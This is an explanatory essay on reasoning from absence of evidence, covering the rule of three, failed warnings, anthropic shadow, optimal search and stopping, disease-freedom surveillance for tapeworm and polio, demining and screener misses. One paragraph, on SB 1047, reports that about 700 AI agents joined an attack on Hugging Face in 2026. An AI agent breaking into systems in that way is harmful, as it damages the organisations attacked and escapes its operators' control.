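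Medical researchers often use a method that needs no prior. If a side effect affects a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that all of *n* patients avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The *rule of three* therefore sets the 95% upper limit on the rate at 3/*n* when nobody in the trial had the side effect. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes how researchers used it to plan a study of a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 such problems, so they also planned to compare these patients with others who had not taken the drug.

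The limit means that a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower. If every rate was equally probable beforehand, the second claim is nearly right too, since Bayes' rule then gives a limit of about 3/(*n* + 1). Otherwise it can be badly wrong. With 150 safe trials, the rule of three puts the limit at 2% per trial. But someone who began 90% sure that the risk was 2%, and 10% sure that there was none, would still give the 2% risk a probability of about 30%.

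*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the 3/*n* rule for samples of more than 30. With ten patients, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* offers a formula for small trials that allows other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.6.

The more serious limitation is that finding no events depends on how well people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were and how long the researchers followed the patients. If doctors notice only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If the drug causes a cancer that takes ten years to appear, a one-year trial of any size provides almost no evidence about it.

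The limit can also make a hazard look more common than it is, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns. When doctors report a side effect that never appeared in the trials, regulatory guidance tells companies to estimate its frequency with the rule of three. This gives the highest rate that fits the trials, and the true rate may be much lower. After a trial of 300 people, the limit is one in 100, even if the side effect affects only one patient in a million.

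### Warnings that have been wrong before

Alexander argues that anyone who is suitably cautious will warn before the danger is certain, and so will usually warn too early. If people treat each early warning as a refutation, they can use the same argument to dismiss every warning, including the one that comes just before the harm.

How much credibility a warner should lose when the threat doesn't appear depends on the probability they gave. In one of Alexander's examples, Penny Panic warns before each election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. You put the chance at 0.00001% per election, Penny puts it at 90%, and you think each of you is equally likely to be right. That gives you a 45% chance of dictatorship at the first election. After three Republican victories without a dictatorship, your estimate for the next election should be 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, she would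 have lost almost no credibility over the same three elections.

Alexander uses Penny to show where his argument stops applying. A drug must become toxic at some dose, and the risk grows as the dose rises. But there is no reason to assume that the Republicans must eventually overthrow democracy, or that the chance increases with each election. For events that aren't inevitable, he recommends starting from a fixed probability and changing it only when evidence arrives. After a failed warning from Penny, you return to your original estimate.

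This distinction is sound but can be hard to apply, because people often disagree about whether a threshold exists within reach. One reader objected that Alexander's examples are either obvious, such as that Castro will die, or assume what is in dispute, such as that Russia will eventually retaliate. Bombing Moscow would presumably start a war, but that doesn't show that sending Ukraine another missile could. We need to estimate how likely the steps people are actually going to take are to cross the threshold.

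The other objection is that a warning can't be tested if failed predictions never count against the warner. A reader complained that warnings about advanced AI can't be falsified because they take the form "of that day and hour knoweth no man". That is a fair complaint against anyone who says only that disaster *might* come, but it has less force against someone who gives a probability for each step. If a warner says 2% every time, 114 safe steps will favour the claim of no danger by about ten to one. At 20%, 11 safe steps are enough. By the same standard, each safe step adds only a little support for the claim of no danger.

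Alexander applied his argument to SB 1047, a Californian bill that aimed to require safety tests for the largest AI systems. Critics said that safety advocates had already worried about systems a hundred times smaller, which turned out to be harmless. He replied that it would be surprising if AI could never hack important systems, so the question was when. AI agents have since broken into a real company's systems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, about 700 agents run by the AI company OpenAI joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The safety of the smaller systems was weak evidence about the larger ones, just as 500 mg was weak evidence about 1,000 mg. The attack doesn't show that people who expected harm from the smaller systems had judged the odds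 well.

### When the hazard would have killed the observer

In all these cases, someone would have been left to record the harm. Other hazards would have left nobody, and philosophers disagree about whether our survival so far is evidence that we are safe from them.

In a standard example, used by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad, every marksman fires, and the prisoner survives. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that the squad had orders to miss, and that otherwise they would all miss by accident one time in a million. A spectator should multiply the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 by a million, which gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the squad missed on purpose. But the prisoner might reason that a dead man can't observe anything, so he was bound to find himself alive whatever the orders were. Both likelihoods would then be 1, and he would learn nothing about the orders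 from having survived.

This seems wrong to me, because the prisoner and the spectator saw the same shots miss. The prisoner takes his survival for granted before weighing the evidence, but his survival is the evidence. Philosophers continue the argument in cosmology, where they ask whether the fact that the physical constants permit life needs explaining. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* cites Sober among those who object that our observations are biased in this way, and argues that the objection fails.

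Selection does matter when somebody picks cases *because* they survived. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) describes David, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but David would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

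Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that a bias of this kind affects Earth's record of asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each million years, and humanity survives an eruption 10% of the time. Of 100 planets like ours, 50 have no eruption in a given million years and 50 have one, but only 5 of those 50 still have people. An eruption therefore appears in the records of 5 out of 55 inhabited planets, or one in 11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest. For events that would certainly have killed everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history.

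Thomas accepts the arithmetic but says it answers the wrong question. It predicts what record survivors will find, given a known eruption rate. We have the record and want to infer the rate, so we must also take into account that anyone survived, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose people have lived through 11 periods with exactly one eruption in total. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, and 10% of eruptions are survivable.

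| Evidence | How strongly it favours the low rate over the high one |
|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 1 to 3.9 |
| Both together | 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues focus on the middle row, where the record does support a higher rate than it appears to. But survival had already favoured the low rate far more strongly, and the total is the same as if you took the record at face value. This is easier to see if you learn the facts in the other order. Once you know that there was one eruption, the chance that life survived it is 10% at either rate, so survival adds no evidence about the rate. Thomas calls the mistake of focusing on the middle row a form of base-rate neglect.

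Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet faces no such danger. She estimates the Earth's eruption rate from its geological record in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, could never have found a fatal eruption in the Earth's past, though Jill could have. But they know the same facts about the Earth, and the only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should be more probable at one eruption rate than at another, and concludes that Jack should agree with Jill.

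The same reasoning applies when an event would certainly be fatal. Thomas compares a long history without such an event to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which is good evidence that heads is rare. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times as likely if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million as it is if the risk is seven in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that this record was misleading, since intelligent observers might need a long time to evolve and so would always find a long safe past. Thomas replies that the long safe past is still evidence, regardless of how we came to observe it.

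Thomas reasons the same way about a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy every planet it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the anthropic shadow and concluded, at 95% confidence, that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas takes the 13.7 billion years without one at face value, applies the rule of three, and gets a minimum of about 4.5 billion years.

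Other writers reached similar conclusions. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that only the likelihood of the evidence should affect the estimate. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the effect disappears under either of the two standard rules for reasoning from one's own existence. One rule, the *self-indication assumption*, favours hypotheses that make your existence more likely, which usually means those with more people. The other, the *self-sampling assumption*, tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers.

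The dispute is therefore now about how anyone should reason from the fact of being a particular person. Thomas assumes that Jill should match her beliefs to the known chances, so if an eruption has a 10% chance, she should give it a probability of 10%. He defends a general version of this principle in *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021), but expects its use here to be controversial. Suppose instead that someone starts out not knowing who they are, and thinks they are equally likely to be anyone in the world. Learning that they are Jacob then favours a world of 10 people over a world of 100 by a factor of ten. Since extinction limits the total number of people, this could raise the estimated risk of extinction. It would do so for Jill as well as for Jack, so it would not support the idea that survivors in particular underestimate the danger.

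People also haven't agreed on a rule for anthropic reasoning. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, develop one that Neal mentioned briefly in 2006 as an alternative to his own. It multiplies the chance that a person with exactly your memories exists by the chance that you would be that person out of all the observers. They argue that the choice of which observers to count doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the group is large enough, but they leave the formal theory to a later paper.

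Even on Thomas's view, the Earth's long history is evidence only about hazards that were present throughout it. Two hundred thousand years without human extinction puts a low upper limit on the risk from asteroids, but we have only ten years of evidence about a technology that people invented ten years ago.

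## When to stop searching and call a place safe

People looking for a threat have to decide where to look next and when to stop. Both decisions depend on the probabilities and on how much time and money a search takes.

### Where to look next

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threat is in place A, a 30% chance that it is in place B, and a 20% chance that there is no threat. A search of A finds a threat that is there 50% of the time, a search of B does so 90% of the time, and both searches take the same effort. The officers should search B first, even though the threat is more likely to be in A, because they have a 27% chance of finding it in B and only a 25% chance in A.

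The general rule is to search the place with the highest value of

probability × detection probability ÷ cost

and to recalculate after each failure. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the rule to the statistician David Blackwell, whose solution appeared in a 1964 paper by Matula. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, found it independently and compared it to shopping where you expect to get the most for each dollar.

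| Failed searches so far | A | B | No threat | Chance of finding it at A next | Chance of finding it at B next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| B | 68.5% | 4.1% | 27.4% | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| B, A | 52.1% | 6.3% | 41.7% | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| B, A, A | 35.2% | 8.5% | 56.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| B, A, A, A | 21.4% | 10.3% | 68.4% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| B, A, A, A, A | 12.0% | 11.5% | 76.6% | 6.0% | 10.3% |

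After B, the officers should search A four times in a row and then go back to B.

To see why the rule works, suppose the officers plan to search both places once. The order doesn't change their chance of finding the threat, but it changes how often they can skip the second search. They can skip A 27% of the time if they start with B, and skip B 25% of the time if they start with A. B should therefore come first if 0.27 times the effort of searching A is more than 0.25 times the effort of searching B, which is true exactly when B has the higher ratio. If any plan puts a lower ratio just before a higher one, swapping the two reduces the expected effort.

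Black proved the rule with a graph that shows each search as a triangle. The base is the search's cost, and the height is the chance, as judged at the start, that this search will be the one to find the threat. Each triangle starts where the last one ended, so together they form a rising slope. The average cost is the area of the triangles plus the area between the slope and the 100% line. Every plan that never gives up on any place uses the same triangles in a different order, so only the area above the slope can change, and it is smallest when the steepest triangles come first. The officers can therefore work out the whole order before they start. In the example, the heights for B are 27%, 2.7% and so on, and those for A are 25%, 12.5%, 6.25%, 3.125% and so on.

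The calculation assumes that repeated searches of the same place fail independently. If a shared cause hides the threat from every search, searching A again is less useful than the table suggests.

The rule also assumes that finding the threat is worth the same wherever it is. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) gives an example with two boxes, each of which costs 10 to search. The object is in box 1 with probability 3/4, but finding it there earns nothing. It is in box 2 with probability 1/4, and finding it there earns 210. Searching box 2 first gains 42.5 on average, while searching box 1 first gains 40. If box 1 cost only 5, searching it first would be better, with an average gain of 45, because it would show at low cost whether box 2 is worth searching.

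Someone hiding an object can also exploit the rule. Lidbetter describes a hider who makes the ratio equal for every box by choosing each box with probability proportional to its search time divided by its detection probability. The searcher then has no reason to start with one box rather than another. This is the hider's best strategy when all boxes have the same detection probability, but not always when the probabilities differ.

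### When another search is not worth its cost

Write *V* for the loss that finding the threat would avoid and *c* for the cost of a search. Another search is worth its cost on its own if

probability × detection probability × *V* > *c*

So the officers should continue while their chance of finding the threat on the next search is above *c*/*V*. If missing a bomb is 50 times as bad as having to search a room, the threshold is 2%. Ross proves that the best plan never stops while the chance for any place is above this threshold.

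When the places are equally probable and a search never misses a threat that is there, if the first place is worth searching, so are all the others. Each failure raises the probability that the threat is in the next place, which strengthens the case for searching it. If officers think it worth opening the first of four rooms, where the chance of finding a bomb is 15%, they should also open the fourth after the first three turn out to be empty. The chance of finding a bomb there is 27.3%, even though a hoax is by then much more probable than a bomb.

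But a search can be worth starting even if the first step alone is not worth its cost. Suppose that searching a room costs 16 and that finding the bomb avoids a loss of 100. The first room has a 15% chance of holding the bomb, so searching it avoids a loss of only 15 on average. If the officers search until they find the bomb or run out of rooms, they avoid a loss of 60 on average. They open an average of 1 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55 = 3.1 rooms, at a cost of 49.6, so the whole search gains 10.4.

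Ross gives a less obvious case in which looking two searches ahead is not enough. The object is in box 1 with probability 40%, and a search there always finds it. Otherwise it is in box 2, where a search finds it 65% of the time. Each search costs 50 and finding the object earns 100. The best one-search plan loses 10 on average and the best two-search plan loses 1, but searching box 1 once and then box 2 up to twice gains about 2. Chew (1973), in *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, found a condition on the penalty for giving up under which it is enough to look as many searches ahead as there are places.

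When searches can miss, it may no longer be right to keep searching to the end. Suppose the officers have an 80% chance of finding a bomb each time they search the room it is in, that misses are independent, and that they search the four rooms in repeated rounds.

| Round | Chance of finding the bomb in the next room |
|---|---|
| First | 12% at the first room, rising to 18.8% at the fourth |
| Second | 4.6%, rising to 5.4% |
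| Third | 1.1%, rising to 1.2% |

The chance still rises within each round, but it drops sharply when the officers return to rooms they have searched. With a threshold of 2%, they should search every room twice and then stop. The chance that the building contains a bomb is then still 5.7%. Stopping means only that another search of this kind is not worth doing, and the officers may still want to keep people out or send for a dog.

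Similarly, the forgetful officer, who picks every room at random, becomes less likely to succeed with each failure. If a search costs a tenth of the loss it might avoid, this officer should stop after three failures, when the next search has a 9.7% chance of success, even though the chance of a bomb in the building is still 38.8%. A colleague who crosses off each searched room should search all four.

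Stopping makes sense in these examples only because a hoax is possible. A room with detection probability *d* fails the test only if its probability is below *c*/(*dV*), which is 2.5% here. If the officers knew that there was a bomb in the building, the probabilities of the four rooms would add up to 100%, so they could not all be below 2.5%. Ross proves in general that if the threat is certain to be in one of the places and the thresholds *c*/(*dV*) add up to less than 1, the searcher should never stop before finding it.

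### Searches that should never end

In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2025) model a researcher who can examine any number of projects in each period. At most one project will succeed, and each is equally likely to be that one. Some projects are cheap, and others cost more and more, without limit. Benkert and Letina prove that the researcher should either never start or continue until something succeeds, even though there may be nothing to find and the search may never end.

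Suppose the search had a last period. In that period the researcher would examine every project worth more than its cost, stopping at one that would only just break even. If all the examined projects failed, the break-even project would become more likely to succeed, and so would be worth more than its cost. Stopping would therefore be a mistake in any period.

The amount of searching shrinks, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that one of the projects will succeed, that success is worth 10, and that the cost of examining projects at position *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1/(1 − *j*). A researcher who plans one period at a time would examine the cheapest 80% of the projects, then another 8%, then 0.8%, then 0.08%, with the total never passing 8/9. If nothing ever succeeds, the chance that a successful project exists falls towards 10%, and the researcher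 keeps searching in ever smaller amounts.

Benkert and Letina use the result to criticise a proposal that managers should set an "alarm clock" to end research projects on time. They argue that someone who sees only a long run of failures may wrongly conclude that a researcher is too stubborn. The warning is fair, but the result depends on being able to search in ever smaller amounts. If keeping the laboratory open costs even a little each year, the later rounds in the example would soon be worth less than that cost, and the researcher should stop. The model also assumes that an examination never overlooks the successful project. If examinations could miss it, each failure would raise the probabilities of the remaining projects by less.

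### Declaring a country free of a disease

Vets and public health officials have to decide whether to stop searching when they have looked for an infection for years and found nothing. If they declare a country free of it, they can end some controls or justify import rules that keep the infection out. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) sets out a way to calculate how confident officials can be that the country is free of the infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes it as the current reference method.

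The method treats a whole system of surveillance as one detector. Its *sensitivity*, *s*, is the chance that it would find at least one case in a given period if the country were infected. Officials follow up every positive result, so the method assumes no false alarms. If *p* is the prior probability that the country is infected, then after a period with no cases

P(free) = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *ps*)

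This is the rule for a search that can miss, applied to a whole country. If *p* is 50% and *s* is 60%, one negative round raises the probability that the country is free of the threat to 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The remaining 29% becomes the prior probability that the threat is present for the next round, and a second negative round raises the probability that the country is free of it to 86%.

A country can also become infected again between rounds. With a 5% chance of that, the 29% rises to 32% before the second round begins, and the second negative result gives only 84%. Reintroduction also limits how confident anyone can ever be, as *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* found for polio in Australia. If the chance of reintroduction per round is *r*, and *r* is less than *s*, the probability of freedom after a negative round levels off at

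(1 − *r*/*s*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

In the example that is 96.5%, however many negative rounds follow. Old results lose value because the infection may have arrived since.

To calculate the sensitivity, officials have to say how common the infection would be if it were there. This figure is the *design prevalence*. If a fraction *P* of animals would be infected, and a test finds an infected animal with probability *t*, then testing *N* animals finds at least one with probability

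1 − (1 − *tP*)ᴺ

If 1% of foxes are infected (the design prevalence), a survey of 300 foxes using a test that detects 80% of infected animals has a 91% chance of finding at least one case, which is the survey's sensitivity. If only one fox in 2,000 is infected, the sensitivity falls to 11%. The calculation is close to the rule of three, which gives the rate that a sample with no positives can rule out.

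Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, applied the method to a fox tapeworm that kills more than 90% of untreated people within ten years of infection. Nobody had ever found it in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway, and all three countries required owners to treat their pets for worms before bringing them in. To keep stricter rules than the rest of the European Union, a country had to show that it was plausibly free of the parasite.

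Starting from a 50% prior in 2000, Wahlström and colleagues put the probability of being free of the parasite at the end of 2009 at 99% for Sweden and 98% for Finland and Norway. Most of the evidence in Sweden came from about 3,000 foxes. Inspections of 88,000 pigs and 207,000 wild boar added very little. A meat inspector had about a 10% chance of noticing the parasite's small marks on a pig's liver and was unlikely to send a sample to a laboratory, which might not have recognised the parasite. The overall chance of detecting an infected pig was therefore about 0.7%.

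By 2009, lowering the prior probability of infection from 50% to 20% made no difference to the result. The design prevalence mattered much more. When Wahlström and colleagues lowered it for foxes from 1% to 0.05%, the probability of freedom fell to 54% for Sweden and 35% for Norway. Finland's stayed at 98%, because biologists there had dissected thousands of voles and lemmings, which also carry the parasite.

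The 99% therefore meant that the tapeworm was probably not in 1% or more of Swedish foxes, but it did not rule out a rarer infection. Wahlström and colleagues estimated a roughly one in seven chance each year that an imported dog would establish the parasite in Sweden, which was hard to reconcile with ten years of freedom from it. They suggested that it might already be present at a low level, or that they had overestimated the risk. In early 2011, about when the paper came out, Swedish vets reported the country's first infected fox.

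### How long polio must go unseen

Polio is harder to declare gone than a disease that always causes symptoms. Only about one infection in 200 with the remaining type of wild virus causes paralysis, so the virus can spread for a long time before a child is paralysed and someone detects it. Vaccination lengthens the gaps between cases, so as eradication gets close, a period without cases becomes weaker evidence that the virus is gone.

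Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, simulated the spread of poliovirus in a population of 200,000. After two years without a paralysed patient, the chance that silent infections were continuing could still be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% certain the virus had gone, and even after five, that chance could be between 0.1% and 1%.

The official rule also uses three years. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio Certification*, a region can apply for certification only when all its countries have gone at least that long without wild virus, with surveillance that meets a set standard. Five of the World Health Organization's six regions have been certified, most recently Africa in 2020.

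Eichner and Dietz assumed that health workers would report every paralysed patient, and did not consider sewage tests. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) includes both incomplete reporting and sewage tests in a model of Nigeria, and applies the formula for freedom from disease month by month. It estimates that in 2014–16 the country's surveillance had only a 5–9% chance per month of detecting the virus if it was spreading at a low level in one of the 774 districts. Even at 7% a month, 23 months without a detection multiply the odds of infection by 0.93²³, or 0.19, which turns even odds into an 84% probability of freedom from infection.

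Nigeria had exactly such a run of 23 months from August 2014, and the full model gave an 85% probability that the virus had gone. In July 2016 it reappeared in Borno, in the north-east. Its genes linked it weakly to a virus last seen there in 2013, so it had probably been spreading undetected. An earlier model, using data up to March 2015, had given a similar probability, 84%. It had also estimated that, if the virus was still there, the chance of detecting a case by the end of 2015 was over 99%, which proved far too confident.

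Conflict had cut off parts of Borno from health workers, which probably explains the error. The fighting disrupted both vaccination and surveillance, so the virus was most likely to survive where people were least able to look for it. Surveillance looked adequate by the usual measure, since most districts were reporting far more cases of paralysis from other causes than the target required. A country's average detection probability is too high if the threat is more likely to be in the areas that were searched least well.

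After the 2016 cases, Nigeria found no more wild virus. Nightingale and colleagues put the probability of freedom at 98% when Africa received its certificate in August 2020. Their model passed 95% about two months sooner than Eichner and Dietz's, which required 2.9 years. They regard both Nigerian periods as support for their method, but the support is limited because an 85% probability is compatible with either outcome. They also found that a less strict design prevalence, one infection in 10,000 people instead of one in 100,000, would have given high confidence by mid-2015, while the virus was still spreading. That is a good reason to prefer the stricter figure, but the choice needs testing in another country.

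The three years have not begun for the world as a whole, because wild polio is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October 2026, up from 21 in all of 2025. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, there were probably more than 8,000 infections behind those 42 cases.

### What "cleared" means for a minefield

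Deminers have to decide when a farmer can safely plough a field. Under the International Mine Action Standards, which the United Nations maintains, land is cleared when deminers have removed or destroyed every explosive hazard in a specified area down to a specified depth. The depth is often between 10 and 20 centimetres, depending on the mines people expect to find and how the land will be used. An earlier UN standard, from the 1990s, required 99.6% clearance, so a field that had held 1,000 mines could have met it with four still in the ground.

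Clearing every mine is a better aim, but nobody can directly observe that a field has none, so in practice the standards also set requirements for the work itself. Deminers must make "all reasonable effort", which means continuing until more effort would be unreasonable for the results expected from it. This is the stopping rule without figures for the loss or the detection probability.

Inspectors often check a sample of the cleared ground. Suppose they recheck a tenth of a field and would find any mine in that part. If the team left one mine, the inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it, so passing the inspection is weak evidence that a single mine doesn't remain. If the team worked badly and left 20 mines scattered at random, the inspectors would find at least one 88% of the time. The inspection is much better evidence about how well the team worked than about whether the field is empty.

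Much of the land that people suspect of being mined has no mines, so surveyors release large areas without clearing them, after interviewing residents, studying records and sometimes testing parts of the ground. Suppose a field has a 2% chance of containing mines and a survey would find signs of them 90% of the time. If the survey finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.2%. That may be acceptable for one field, but among 500 such fields, about one would still have mines.

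Mines may also remain below the specified depth or just outside the boundary, and floods or erosion can bring them to the surface. The standards call the remaining danger *residual risk*. A farmer who wants to dig a well in cleared land therefore needs to know how deep the deminers searched.

### Screeners who stop too soon

Hundreds of times a day, airport screeners and radiologists decide when to stop searching, usually without calculating anything, and they almost never find what they are looking for. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* that people searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30% and took less time to decide that nothing was there.

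Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

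A screener's "nothing there" is therefore weaker evidence than tests with many targets suggest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bags contain a prohibited item. A screener who misses 7% of these lets seven through, and one who misses 30% lets 30 through. The chance that a cleared bag contains a prohibited item rises from 0.07% to 0.3%.

Some of this early quitting is what the stopping rule recommends. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, another second of searching is worth about a fiftieth as much as it would be if half the bags did. People in a laboratory, who lose little by missing an object, may be right to hurry. At an airport or in a cancer clinic, a miss does great harm, and the harm falls on people other than the searcher who saved time by moving on.

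Airports try to correct for this by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners find something more often. Another approach is to make it take more effort to report that nothing is there. In *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, Durgin, McDaniel and Moher (2026) asked people whether there was a vertical line among tilted ones. When "no" took three key presses and "yes" took one, people searched longer before answering "no" and missed fewer vertical lines than when it was the other way round. The experiment did not vary how rare the vertical lines were, so it is unclear how much the extra key presses would help someone who sees one weapon in thousands of bags.
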